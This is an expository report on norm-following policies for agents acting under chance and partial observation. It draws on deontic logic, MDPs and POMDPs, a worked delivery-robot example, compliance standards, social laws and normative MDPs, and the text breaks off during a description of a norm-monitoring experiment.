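# Robust norm-following policies under chance and partial observation

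## Norms, chance and incomplete observation

A norm-following policy is a decision rule that an artificial agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that acts for its user, uses to do a job while following certain norms. The norms may come from law, safety regulations, an employer's instructions or ordinary courtesy. Following them is fairly simple to program when every action has its intended effect and the agent can observe every fact the norms depend on. Robots seldom work under these conditions. Their wheels slip, their sensors give wrong readings, and a closed door may hide the fact that determines whether a norm applies.

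Research on the problem takes its vocabulary of norms from deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, which became a full branch of symbolic logic with Georg Henrik von Wright's work in 1951. It also borrows the Markov decision process, a 1950s model for choosing actions whose outcomes are uncertain, from operations research, the mathematical study of planning and logistics.

### Norms and their violation

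A norm is a rule about what an agent must do, must not do or may do. An obligation requires something, a prohibition rules something out, and a permission leaves something open. Logicians usually take one of these notions as basic and define the others from it. On the traditional scheme in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* (2006), with $O$ for "it is obligatory that", $F$ for "it is forbidden that", $P$ for "it is permissible that" and $\neg$ for "not", the definitions are

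$$F\,p = O\,\neg p, \qquad P\,p = \neg O\,\neg p.$$

Leaving a gate open is forbidden if a rule requires it to stay shut, and permissible otherwise. The scheme relies on the assumption that nothing is both obligatory and forbidden, which some logicians contest.

The logic of obligation resembles the logic of necessity, except that whatever is necessary is true, whereas people can do what is forbidden or fail to do what is obligatory. A useful theory therefore has to cover what happens when an agent violates a norm.

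Many norms apply only under a condition. For example, a driver must switch on the headlights if it is dark. Logicians write such a conditional obligation as $O(q \mid p)$, which means that given $p$, it ought to be that $q$. A contrary-to-duty obligation is a conditional obligation whose condition is the violation of another duty. Prakken and Sergot, in *Dyadic Deontic Logic and Contrary-to-Duty Obligations*, give the example of holiday cottage regulations that ban fences but require any fence that is put up to be white.

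An owner who puts up a white fence obeys the rule that any fence must be white but still violates the ban on fences, so any fine for having a fence remains payable. Prakken and Sergot contrast this with a third rule, under which a cottage by the sea may have a fence. The seaside owner violates nothing, because this rule makes an exception to the ban. The white-fence rule makes no exception, so a program that treated both rules as overrides of the ban would wrongly cancel the inland owner's fine.

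Contrary-to-duty obligations are awkward to formalise. The standard example comes from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm. Jones ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. Jones does not go. All four sentences seem true together. But in standard deontic logic, the best-known system, the most direct translations of the first two sentences imply that Jones ought to tell his neighbours he is coming, and those of the last two imply that he ought not to. The system does not allow both duties, so the translated sentences contradict each other. Other translations avoid the contradiction but make one of the sentences a consequence of another.

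Prakken and Sergot trace the failure to standard deontic logic's division of possible situations into ideal and non-ideal ones, with no grades in between. They instead order situations from better to worse, an idea that goes back to Bengt Hansson and David Lewis. On this account, $O(q \mid p)$ is true when $q$ holds in all the best situations where $p$ holds. For the cottage, situations without a fence come first, those with a white fence second, and those with a fence of any other colour last. The best situations overall have no fence, and the best situations with a fence have a white one, so both duties are true at once. Prakken and Sergot think the ordering also needs conditions that make the less-than-ideal situations resemble the ideal ones as closely as possible, but they found those conditions hard to state. Methods that rank violations by severity also rely on orderings of this general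 kind.

Separating the two duties in time, so that the second replaces the first once the agent breaks it, does not always help either. This works for a duty to report an accident one has caused, but not for the rule that one must not kill but, if one does, must kill gently, because killing gently breaks the first duty and fulfils the second in the same act.

### Markov decision processes

In a Markov decision process (MDP), time runs in steps. At each step the agent sees the state of the world and chooses an action, which brings a reward and leads to a new state. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define the model by four components:

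- a finite set $S$ of states;
- a finite set $A$ of actions;
- a transition function $T(s,a,s')$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- a reward function $R(s,a)$, the expected immediate reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$.

"Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the world, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future. For example, if a duty takes effect only after a violation, the state has to record that the violation happened.

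A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state. To compare policies one needs a measure of long-run success, and the usual choice is the expected sum of discounted rewards. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward by $\gamma$ for each step of delay, so a reward $t$ steps away counts $\gamma^t$ times its face value. The same sum results if rewards count in full but the run ends after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted sum from that state onward, and it satisfies

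$$V_\pi(s) = R(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,\pi(s),s')\,V_\pi(s').$$

There is one such linear equation for each state, and together they have exactly one solution. The best achievable value $V^*$ satisfies a similar condition, the Bellman equation, in which the agent picks the best action instead of following a fixed rule:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big].$$

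In each state, an optimal policy takes an action that achieves this maximum. The policy need not depend on the history or the time step, and the same policy is optimal from every starting state.

The *Finite Markov Decision Processes* chapter has a small example in which chance matters: a robot that collects empty cans in an office. Its battery is either high or low. With a low battery the robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back to recharge. Searching leaves the battery low with probability $\beta$. Otherwise the battery runs flat, someone has to rescue the robot, the reward is $-3$, and the battery returns to high. With $r_s$ and $r_w$ for the expected number of cans from searching and from waiting, the Bellman equation for the low-battery state is the largest of three expressions:

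$$V^*(\text{low}) = \max \begin{cases} \beta\,[\,r_s + \gamma V^*(\text{low})\,] + (1-\beta)\,[-3 + \gamma V^*(\text{high})\,] & \text{(search)}\\ r_w + \gamma V^*(\text{low}) & \text{(wait)}\\ \gamma V^*(\text{high}) & \text{(recharge)} \end{cases}$$

In the equation, the $-3$ for stranding is a penalty that other rewards can outweigh, not a prohibition. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the optimal policy is to search on a low battery, even though the robot will occasionally strand itself.

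Value iteration is a common way to solve the Bellman equation. It starts with a value of zero for every state, puts these values into the right-hand side to get new ones, and repeats. If one stops when every state's value changes by less than $\varepsilon$ in a round, the policy that is best according to the final values falls short of the optimum by at most $2\varepsilon\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ in any state. Kaelbling and colleagues use this bound as their stopping rule. The bound grows quickly as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so agents that give more weight to future rewards need more rounds for the same guarantee.

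### Hidden states and beliefs

An MDP allows any amount of uncertainty about what an action will do and none about where the agent is now. Kaelbling and colleagues open with a robot for which this is unrealistic. It moves through an office building, sometimes stays put when it means to move or goes too far, and sometimes takes a corridor for a corner. A partially observable MDP (POMDP) adds two components to the four above: a finite set of observations, and a function $O(s',a,o)$ that gives the probability of observing $o$ after action $a$ has led to state $s'$. (This $O$ has nothing to do with the $O$ of obligation; both are standard.)

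An agent that reacts only to its latest observation performs badly, because it does the same thing in every place that looks the same. Acting on the most probable state is better but still inadequate. For example, a lost robot may do best to look for a landmark, but it has no reason to look for one if it treats its best guess as certain. The usual solution is a belief state $b$, which gives each state $s$ a probability $b(s)$ given everything the agent has done and observed.

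The agent revises its belief after each step by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose it held belief $b$, took action $a$ and then observed $o$. Its new probability for a state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \Pr(s' \mid o,a,b) = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s',a,b)\,\Pr(s' \mid a,b)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The first factor in the numerator simplifies, because the observation depends only on the action and the state it led to, which makes the factor equal to $O(s',a,o)$. For the second factor, the agent could have reached $s'$ from any state it might have been in before, so one adds up those routes, each with its own probability. This gives

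$$b'(s') = \frac{O(s',a,o)\sum_{s} T(s,a,s')\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a,b)}.$$

The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all $s'$, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows how the formula works when actions can fail. A robot is in a corridor of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the robot recognises on arrival, and the other three look identical. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. If the robot runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. The robot starts by giving each of the three plain squares a probability of one third. It moves east and does not see the goal, so the probabilities for squares one, two and four become 0.100, 0.450 and 0.450. After a second move east, again without seeing the goal, they become 0.100, 0.164 and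 0.736. The robot is now fairly confident that it started in the fourth square, east of the goal, and is still there against the end wall. It cannot rule out the first square, because both moves might have gone the wrong way.

The belief state holds everything in the history that bears on the present state, so the agent can discard its record of past actions and observations. A POMDP therefore amounts to an MDP whose states are beliefs. The reward for an action at a belief is the average $r(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$, and the Bellman equation becomes

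$$V^*(b) = \max_a\Big[r(b,a) + \gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a)\,V^*(b_{a,o})\Big],$$

where $b_{a,o}$ is the updated belief. The price of this reduction is that there are infinitely many beliefs, even over two states, so the table of values that serves for an ordinary MDP no longer suffices. In return, the equation covers information-gathering without any special machinery. Looking, asking and measuring are actions like any others. They are worth taking when the better choices they allow later make up for their cost.

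An agent that is unsure of its surroundings has to base its decisions on uncertain beliefs, including decisions about whether to comply with a norm. For such agents, Nickles and Rettinger (2009), in *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes with Behavioral Norms*, propose building norms into the decision model itself. They expect this to be more efficient than consulting a separate list of norms before every step. Their paper is an extended abstract with no implementation. It offers proposals for discussion, including logical constraints on what the agent may believe.

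A decentralised POMDP (Dec-POMDP) models a team of agents that act at the same time. Their joint action determines the next state and a single reward for the whole team. Each agent must choose its actions using only its own observations.

### The delivery robot

From here on, this report uses an invented example small enough to work by hand. A robot with a parcel to deliver stands outside a room. Someone is asleep inside with probability 0.3; otherwise the room is empty. A norm forbids the robot to enter while someone is asleep there. This prohibition is conditional, so the robot may enter when the room is empty.

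The robot can enter the room for a reward of 10, take a detour that avoids the room for a reward of 6, or take a sensor reading, which subtracts 1 from the total reward. It may take at most two readings before it chooses between the room and the detour. The task therefore lasts at most three steps, so the example leaves out discounting. The rewards do not depend on whether anyone is asleep, so the norm has to be included in the calculation separately from the rewards. On the rewards alone, the robot would always go in, because 10 is more than 6.

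The sensor reports either "occupied" or "empty", and it makes two kinds of error. It misses a sleeper with probability 0.1, and it raises a false alarm in an empty room with probability 0.2. A reading does not wake anyone or change the room, so the sum over earlier states in the belief update drops out and only the sensor's error rates matter. After one "empty" reading, the probability that someone is asleep is

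$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1}{0.3 \times 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8} = \frac{0.03}{0.59} \approx 0.051.$$

After one "occupied" reading it is

$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.9}{0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2} = \frac{0.27}{0.41} \approx 0.659.$$

The second figure may look low for a sensor that detects nine sleepers in ten. But the room is empty more often than not, and in a fifth of those cases the sensor reports a sleeper anyway. Two "empty" readings in a row bring the probability down to

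$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.1^2}{0.3 \times 0.1^2 + 0.7 \times 0.8^2} = \frac{0.003}{0.451} \approx 0.0067.$$

This last calculation assumes that, given the state of the room, the two readings err independently. If the sensor missed the sleeper because of a thick blanket, it would probably miss the sleeper again. If the second reading always repeats the first, it adds no information and the belief stays at 0.051. Even with independent errors, no number of "empty" readings brings the probability to zero.

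### Two difficulties

The first difficulty comes from chance. Nickles and Rettinger define the types of norm with a mark $V$ for undesirable states. An action is forbidden when every state it can lead to carries the mark, obligatory when refraining from it is forbidden, and permissible when it is not forbidden. These definitions are clear when each action has one outcome, but an action with several possible outcomes is permissible if even one of them is unmarked, however improbable. Suppose the delivery robot means to stop just short of the open door, overshoots, and rolls into the room where someone is sleeping. Its action was permissible because the outcome it intended was unmarked, yet the result is a violation. Forbidding every action that could end in a marked state would be too strict, since a robot whose wheels sometimes slip could then never drive past the door. An agent therefore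 needs to consider how probable a violation is, not only whether one is possible.

The second difficulty is incomplete observation. Whether the norm about the sleeping person applies depends on the room, not on the robot's belief about it. If the robot's belief that someone is asleep is 0.051, entering is still either forbidden, because someone is asleep, or permitted, because the room is empty, and the robot has to choose without knowing which. Contrary-to-duty obligations make this worse, because a robot that cannot tell whether it has violated a norm also cannot tell whether the duty that follows from the violation has taken effect.

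## What robustness means for an agent that follows norms

A policy is robust if the agent using it still follows its norms when something goes wrong. An agent can fail because of chance or partial observation, but also because its model contains wrong numbers, because another agent breaks the rules, or because it has just broken one itself. Protecting against one of these problems does not protect against the others. Anyone who claims that a policy is robust therefore has to say which problems it covers and how often the agent may still fail.

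### Five kinds of robustness

The delivery robot can lack any one of the following five kinds of robustness while having the other four:

- Coping with unlucky outcomes in a correct model. The robot knows exactly how often its wheels slip, but it takes the shortest route, right beside the open door, and slips into the room where someone is asleep. A route along the far wall would have kept it out.
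- Recovering after a violation. The robot keeps to the far wall and almost never slips into the room. When it does, its policy makes it carry on as usual, so it announces the parcel over its loudspeaker instead of leaving quietly and reporting what happened.
- Tolerating faulty perception. The model correctly states that the sensor misses one sleeper in ten. The robot treats the reading as a fact anyway and enters after a single "empty".
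- Tolerating wrong probabilities. The robot weighs its readings correctly by Bayes' rule, but the staff have started working night shifts and now sleep in the room far more often than the model's 0.3. The robot's belief that someone is asleep is too low every time.
- Tolerating other agents who deviate. The building's rules tell all robots to keep right, and the delivery robot's policy relies on this. A second robot comes down the wrong side of the corridor, and the delivery robot swerves through the door to avoid it.

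These categories overlap somewhat. A sensor that breaks down completely is a fault of perception, and it also makes the model's error rates wrong. But the categories are still different because they need different remedies. A second sensor reading helps against missed sleepers but not against slipping wheels. Some researchers also call a policy robust when it is the most compliant one available. This definition is useful when every option breaks some norm.

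### Standards of compliance

How strictly the agent has to comply is a separate question. Call one complete sequence of states and actions a run, and let $\text{Viol}$ be the event that the run contains a violation. For a policy $\pi$, the usual standards are:

- no possible run contains a violation (sure compliance);
- $\Pr_\pi(\text{Viol}) = 0$ (almost-sure compliance);
- $\Pr_\pi(\text{Viol}) \le \delta$ for some small $\delta$ (a chance constraint);
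- $\mathbb{E}_\pi[C] \le d$, where $C$ is the total violation cost of the run and $d$ is a budget;
- a bound such as $\Pr_\pi(\text{Viol}) \le \delta$ that holds for every probability model in a given set, the uncertainty set.

Sure and almost-sure satisfaction are different requirements. *Sure-almost-sure and Sure-limit-sure Window Mean Payoff in Markov Decision Processes* (Gaba, 2026) defines sure satisfaction by ignoring the probabilities and treating the environment as an opponent who may pick any possible outcome. Almost-sure satisfaction keeps the probabilities and disregards whatever has probability zero. A standard example, from *Almost-Sure Termination by Guarded Refinement* (2024), is a program that tosses a fair coin until it gets tails. The probability that it is still tossing after $n$ tosses is $(1/2)^n$, which shrinks towards zero, so the program gets tails with probability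 1. If a norm obliges an agent to get tails eventually, the agent complies almost surely but not surely, because an endless run of heads is possible. The same holds for a robot that must report a violation over a radio link that works half the time, if the robot keeps trying until the message gets through.

The example has to use an obligation because the two standards coincide for prohibitions in an MDP, according to *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013). A run that breaks a prohibition does so at a particular step. Up to that step, the run consists of finitely many events, each with a probability above zero, so the product of their probabilities is also above zero. The delivery robot's norm is a prohibition, and no number of "empty" readings rules out a sleeper, so the robot must always take the detour under both standards.

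The difference also matters when choosing a planning program. Contingent planning, which produces plans that branch on what the agent observes, requires every path to reach the goal. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (2015) includes an example where a strategy reaches the goal with probability 1 but no strategy reaches it on every path.

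Sure compliance depends only on which outcomes are possible, so it still holds when the probabilities are wrong, as long as no outcome assumed to be impossible can actually occur. However, a single improbable outcome can rule out every useful policy. Designers who cannot accept this usually use a chance constraint or a cost budget instead.

These two are related. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven ways of writing a safety constraint, some of which limit each step rather than the run as a whole. They consider chance constraints over a whole run hard to solve directly, and most of the work they review relies on approximations or extra assumptions. One common approximation uses the inequality

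$$\Pr_\pi(\text{at least one violation}) \le \mathbb{E}_\pi[\text{number of violations}].$$

The inequality holds because a run with any violations adds 1 to the count on the left and at least 1 to the count on the right. A planner can therefore satisfy the chance constraint by keeping the expected number of violations below $\delta$.

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to set costs so that a constraint on their expected total limits the probability of any unsafe step to $\delta$. In a run of $T+1$ steps, each step in an unsafe state has cost $1-\delta/(T+1)$ and each step in a safe state has cost $-\delta/(T+1)$. If $N$ steps are unsafe, the total is $N-\delta$. Requiring an expected total of at most zero keeps the expected number of unsafe steps at or below $\delta$, and the probability of any unsafe step can be no higher than that number. With discounting,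 the probability can exceed $\delta$ by an amount of the order of $\delta T(1-\gamma)$ unless one tightens the constraint. A policy can also meet the chance constraint but fail the cost constraint. For example, a policy that commits fifty violations in one run out of a hundred, and none in the rest, has a violation probability of 0.01 but an expected 0.5 violations per run. With $\delta = 0.01$, a planner that uses the cost constraint would reject this policy even though it meets the chance constraint.

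A limit on expected damage still allows the damage to vary widely between runs. In a small MDP from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), the agent can go left, which brings one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or go right and stop. If damage must never exceed 5 units, the best policy goes left five times and then right, so every run ends with exactly 5 units. If only the expected damage must stay within a budget $c$, an optimal policy goes left with probability $c/(1+c)$ at each step. With $c=5$, that probability is 5/6. The average damage is still 5 units, but about a third of runs, $(5/6)^6 \approx 0.33$, end with more than that.

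Phrases such as "safe with high probability" need careful reading. The theorem in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) guarantees, with probability at least $1-2\delta$ over the randomness of the learning process, that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode of learning. The cost of an individual run may still exceed the budget.

A designer may want two standards at once, such as a strict guarantee for the worst case and better performance in the likely cases. Gaba studies such combinations for requirements on average payoff over a limited stretch of time. Even when separate policies meet the two requirements, finding a single policy that meets both can take new methods and more memory.

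### Plans, policies and execution

A fixed plan is a list of actions chosen in advance, whereas under a policy each action can depend on what has happened so far. "Read twice, then enter" is a fixed plan for the delivery robot. The robot enters whatever the sensor reports, so the two readings are wasted and it violates the norm whenever someone is asleep, which has probability 0.3.

"Read twice, enter only if both say empty, and otherwise take the detour" is a policy. A violation now requires a sleeper and two misses in a row:

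$$0.3 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.003.$$

This figure is smaller than the robot's belief of 0.0067 when it enters after two "empty" readings, because the 0.003 is an average over all runs, including those in which the robot takes the detour. The belief is the probability of a violation given that the robot goes in. A chance constraint can limit either probability, and a designer should say which. With a bound of 0.005, for instance, the policy satisfies a constraint on the average over all runs but violates one on only the runs in which the robot goes in.

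The 0.003 is a property of a policy within a model. Whether the real robot achieves it also depends on execution, which is everything that happens while the robot carries out the policy. If a loose cable makes the sensor report "empty" every time, the policy will send the robot in every time. A program that monitors the sensor during execution could detect that it has not reported a sleeper for weeks and stop the robot, without any change to the policy. Robust execution cannot make up for a bad plan, though. If the plan is "read twice, then enter" whatever the readings, correcting each wheel slip makes the robot more likely to reach a sleeping person.

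### Whether doing nothing is safe

A robot that is unsure what to do can obey prohibitions on actions, such as entering a room, by standing still. Standing still can violate a prohibition on states, for example if the robot stops in a fire exit and blocks it. It also fails for obligations. If the robot has to deliver medicine by noon, it violates that obligation by still standing in the corridor at noon.

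*A Semantic Framework for Socially Adaptive Agents* (van Riemsdijk, Dennis et al., 2015) describes a care robot with two duties. The family requires it to leave the patient's room as soon as they come in, and the physician requires it to hold a device on request. When the family arrives just as the physician makes the request, the robot cannot do both, so it shuts down. This satisfies what the paper calls weak norm compliance, which covers only the steps an agent takes and exempts the step of aborting, but neither the family nor the physician would find it acceptable.

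Strong norm compliance closes the loophole by requiring that at least one infinite run exist and that every step of every possible run satisfy the norms. An agent may still wait whenever the norms permit it, which leaves the world unchanged while its record of pending duties advances. Stopping always counts as a violation, because an agent stops only when it has no compliant step left.

Some sets of norms are safe on this definition for any agent. If every norm only forbids an action at the next step, the agent can always wait. A norm of the form "do A before B" is also safe, though an agent may satisfy it by waiting forever and never doing B. Obligations to act at the next step are safe if the agent can perform the required action whenever the duty applies and no two duties ever apply together. The care robot's norms fail the second condition. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary,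 since an agent might also comply by avoiding situations in which its duties conflict. The execution mechanism that van Riemsdijk and colleagues propose considers only the current state, which reduces computation but means that the agent can enter a conflict it could have avoided.

In their framework, every action has exactly one result. If actions can fail, whether the agent can perform the required action becomes a matter of degree. Suppose a robot must leave a room and the door jams one time in a thousand. No plan can then achieve strong compliance, so the robot's designer has to settle for one of the probabilistic standards.

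### What a norm-competent agent needs

So far the agent has known which norms exist and when they apply. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) ask what a machine would need to handle norms as people do. They define a norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in a context, which enough members of a community follow and demand that others follow. Most planning research uses the word more broadly, counting a rule as a norm whether or not anyone obeys it. Under the narrower definition, queuing for coffee is a norm, but putting milk in it is only a widespread preference because people don't demand it of others.

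From this they derive six requirements:

- The agent must connect each type of norm to its planning. Prescriptions create goals, permissions confirm goals the agent already has, and prohibitions stop it from pursuing a goal.
- It must recognise its context and activate the norms that belong there. When the researchers asked people which prescriptions applied in various everyday scenes, 95% of the norms people named belonged to one scene only.
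- It must estimate how many people actually obey each norm.
- It must estimate how strongly the community demands obedience, on a scale that runs from "frowned upon" to "forbidden" and from "suggested" to "required".
- When norms conflict, it must use these strengths to keep the cost of violations low.
- It must store its norms in some organised form, possibly a network with the most widely shared norms at the centre.

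Checking every possible action against every norm would take too much computation, so Malle and colleagues suggest limiting the contexts in which the agent works and letting the prescriptions for the current context guide most of its planning.

The list is a set of requirements rather than a tested system, and it contains no standard of compliance of the kind set out above. It is useful here because it identifies another source of failure, which is misjudging the context. A delivery robot that mistakes a bedroom for a storeroom may fail even if its policy for storerooms is flawless. Recognising the context is a form of perception, so a robust agent needs to treat the context as uncertain, just as it does whether anyone is asleep. The strength of a norm is also an estimate, and a policy that weighs norms against each other can go wrong if that estimate is off.

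### Other agents and social laws

When several agents share a space, a designer can impose a social law, a set of restrictions on what each may do, such as a rule to keep right. Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2008) ask in *Robust Normative Systems* how much disobedience such a law can withstand. Agents may disobey by accident, because they never received the rules, or on purpose, because they benefit from disobeying. Some, such as computer viruses, disobey for no rational reason.

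Their example has four agents at a conference who share one printer, two scanners and three PCs. Agent a needs the printer and a PC, b needs the printer and a scanner, c needs a scanner and a PC, and d needs only a scanner. A law requires every agent to release its equipment once it has held everything it needs at the same time, so that each agent keeps getting its turn. If a or b ignores the law, it can hold the only printer forever, so both must comply. It is not enough for only a and b to comply, because c and d could each keep a scanner and leave b without one. The law works if either c or d also complies, so it tolerates one deviant agent, provided that agent is c or d. Ågotnes and colleagues also define a cruder measure, $k$-robustness, which counts how many agents can deviate before the law stops working. Their model contains no probabilities.

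*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) considers how institutions should respond to agents that break norms. It proposes a system that monitors behaviour, classifies the type of disobedience and passes each case to a suitable form of enforcement.

*Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments*, by Fernandez, Probine and colleagues, defines robustness for environments with chance. The paper, written for a workshop at the planning conference ICAPS 2026, assumes that all agents obey the law and measures how much they still interfere with each other. Each agent plans optimally in an MDP where all the others follow a default policy, such as standing still. Let $E_i$ be the expected reward that agent $i$ would earn if the others did follow that policy. The environment is $\alpha$-robust if every agent $i$ has an expected reward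 of at least $\alpha E_i$ when all agents carry out their plans together, whichever optimal plans they choose. An $\alpha$ of 0.9 means that no agent loses more than a tenth of its expected reward by ignoring the others when it plans.

To find the largest such $\alpha$, Fernandez and colleagues solve a series of MDPs:

1. For each agent, solve the solitary MDP and record $E_i$, along with all the actions that are optimal in each state.
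2. For each agent $i$, build a worst-case MDP in which a single imaginary controller moves all the agents. It may use only the actions recorded in step 1, and it tries to make agent $i$'s reward as low as possible. Call the resulting reward $F_i$.
3. Take the smallest ratio, $\alpha^* = \min_i F_i/E_i$.

The solitary MDPs are small because each involves only one agent's actions. The worst-case MDPs stay manageable as long as few actions tie for best. When many tie, the controller has to consider all their combinations.

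The tests used two simulated agents on grids two squares wide and up to about fifteen long, with a penalty of 1 for each step and 100 for a collision. When moves never failed, agents that drove in separate lanes had an $\alpha$ of 1. Agents that had to swap corners had a low $\alpha$, because each could change lanes anywhere and the worst combination of choices led to a crash. A law that made them drive clockwise and change lanes at the last possible moment raised $\alpha$ to 1. When moves could fail, no law of this kind raised $\alpha$ to 1. The definition assumes positive rewards, but the tests used penalties, for which $F_i/E_i$ would be 1 or more. The reported values lie between 0 and 1, so they must come from a variant for penalties, which Fernandez and colleagues mention but do not write out.

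In a second set of tests, agents could move fast at a cost of 1 and risk slipping, or move slowly at a cost of 2 without that risk. A law that required slow driving removed the effect of chance. When fast moves were unreliable, this law lowered the cost that agents driving in opposite directions in separate lanes could each count on. It also helped agents swapping corners under the clockwise law on short grids, but on long grids the extra cost of moving slowly outweighed the benefit of preventing collisions.

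## Norms as penalties and norms as constraints

The social laws that Fernandez and colleagues tested help only if the agents obey them. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) distinguishes two ways of enforcing norms on software agents. Regimentation makes violations impossible, as a locked door does. Sanctioning leaves agents free to violate a norm but penalizes them when they do, as a fine does. Similarly, some methods for computing policies treat a norm as a penalty that the agent weighs against its other rewards, while others treat it as a constraint that rules out certain policies, however much reward they would bring.

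### Normative MDPs

Moser Silva Fagundes and various coauthors have worked on the penalty approach since 2010. Their model, the normative Markov decision process (NMDP), adds to an MDP a set of norms and a measure of how well somebody enforces them. Meneguzzi, Logan and Fagundes (2014), in *Norm Monitoring with Asymmetric Information*, write it as

$$\langle S, A, T, R, N, D\rangle.$$

The states, actions and transition probabilities are those of an ordinary MDP, and the reward $R(s)$ depends only on the state. $N$ is the set of norms. The detection function $D$ gives, for each norm $n$, the probability $D(n)$ that the enforcing authority notices a violation of it. Each norm has five parts:

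- its type, either obligation or prohibition;
- the roles of the agents it applies to;
- an activation condition, which determines when it applies;
- a normative condition, which describes what the agent must or must not bring about;
- a penalty for violating it.

An agent violates a prohibition when the activation condition and the normative condition both hold, and an obligation when the activation condition holds but the normative condition does not. For the delivery robot, the activation condition is that someone is asleep in the room, and the normative condition is that the robot is in the room. The model leaves out permissions because an agent cannot violate one.

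If the sanctions are only fines, the expected reward in a state is the ordinary reward minus each fine times its probability:

$$R(s) - \sum_{n\ \text{violated in}\ s} D(n)\,\rho_n(s),$$

where $\rho_n(s)$ is the size of the fine for norm $n$. The agent then solves the MDP as usual. In the simplest case, where a violation brings an extra reward $g$ and risks a fine $f$ but changes nothing else, violating pays if $g > D(n)\,f$. The formula adds up the fines for different norms, which assumes that enough minor violations can outweigh a serious one.

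Sanctions can also change what happens next. In the earliest version of the model, by Fagundes, Billhardt and Ossowski (2010), in *Reasoning about Norm Compliance with Rational Agents*, a sanction can take actions away from the agent or alter their chances of success. The agent builds its decision problem in four steps:

1. It chooses which norms it is willing to consider violating.
2. For each of those norms, it copies its MDP and changes the copy to describe life after the sanction.
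3. It makes violations of the remaining norms impossible in the copies, by deleting prohibited actions and, where an action is obligatory, deleting all the others.
4. It connects the original to the copies. If a violating action leads to state $s'$ with probability $T(s,a,s')$ and detection has probability $P$, the agent reaches $s'$ in the copy with probability $P\,T(s,a,s')$ and $s'$ in the original with probability $(1-P)\,T(s,a,s')$.

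Suppose the building manager cancels the delivery robot's door pass if he catches it in a room with a sleeper. In the copy of the MDP, the doors no longer open, so the robot earns less from then on. This loss of future reward deters the robot without any fine. The robot's policy also accounts for the chance that the violation goes undetected, because the robot then stays in the original MDP.

*Using Normative Markov Decision Processes for evaluating electronic contracts* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues, 2012) applies the model to an agent deciding whether to sign a contract. The agent computes its best policy under the contract's norms and sanctions, then calculates the risk that this policy will violate the norms, rather than setting a limit on that risk beforehand. *Design and evaluation of norm-aware agents based on Normative Markov Decision Processes* (Fagundes, Ossowski and colleagues,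 2016) measures how much an agent loses by following the norms, using one type of agent that always complies and another that complies only when it benefits from doing so.

Planning takes more computation when there are many norms, because the state has to record the status of each one. Krishnamoorthy (2019), in *A Computational Framework for Norm-Aware Reasoning in Autonomous Systems*, reduces the work by solving a separate small MDP for each combination of norms that can be active together. During execution, the agent looks up which norms are active and follows the policy for that combination. Switching between policies can trap the agent in a loop, because one policy may send it to a state where other norms apply and the policy for those norms sends it straight back. The agent watches for repeated state-action pairs, and if it finds a loop, it uses a policy computed for all the norms involved.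 In tests on randomly generated MDPs, computation time for a single MDP containing every norm grew exponentially with the number of norms. The modular method was much faster, and its reward was only slightly lower. If all the norms interact, however, it has to solve the full MDP.

### Detection and its cost

The authority can influence the agent's choice by changing the detection probability as well as the fine. *Decentralised Norm Monitoring in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2016) works out how often somebody must check posts in an online forum. A good post is worth 1 to its author, and a bad post is worth $\kappa > 1$ if it appears. If a monitor checks each post with probability $m$ and blocks the bad ones, a bad post is worth $\kappa(1-m)$ on average. This equals 1 when $m = 1 - 1/\kappa$, so above that rate a bad post is worth less than a good one, even without a fine. If the members have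 to do the checking themselves, however, they have no reason to continue once checks have stopped everyone from posting badly.

Detection also costs money. Fagundes, Ossowski and Meneguzzi (2014), in *Analyzing the tradeoff between efficiency and cost of norm enforcement*, simulated agents travelling along lanes, with a norm for each lane's direction of travel. The agents could not see each other, and every move failed with probability 0.01. An authority that caught an agent going the wrong way fined it and turned it round. With ten agents, the authority's profit from fines was highest when the detection probability was 0.03. Fagundes and colleagues warn that enforcement this weak may leave so many agents going the wrong way that the norms no longer coordinate traffic.

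These agents knew the detection probability. Meneguzzi and colleagues consider agents that have to guess or learn it. Their test, the Parking World, is a grid of 25 cells that an agent crosses from corner to corner. The agent earns 1 for reaching the far corner and loses 0.04 for each visit to an ordinary cell. It is not allowed to stop in the centre cell. If it stops there, it earns 0.5 if nobody notices and loses 1 if the authority does. Eleven agents each learned a policy for a different detection probability, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and then moved to a world where the probability was 0.5.

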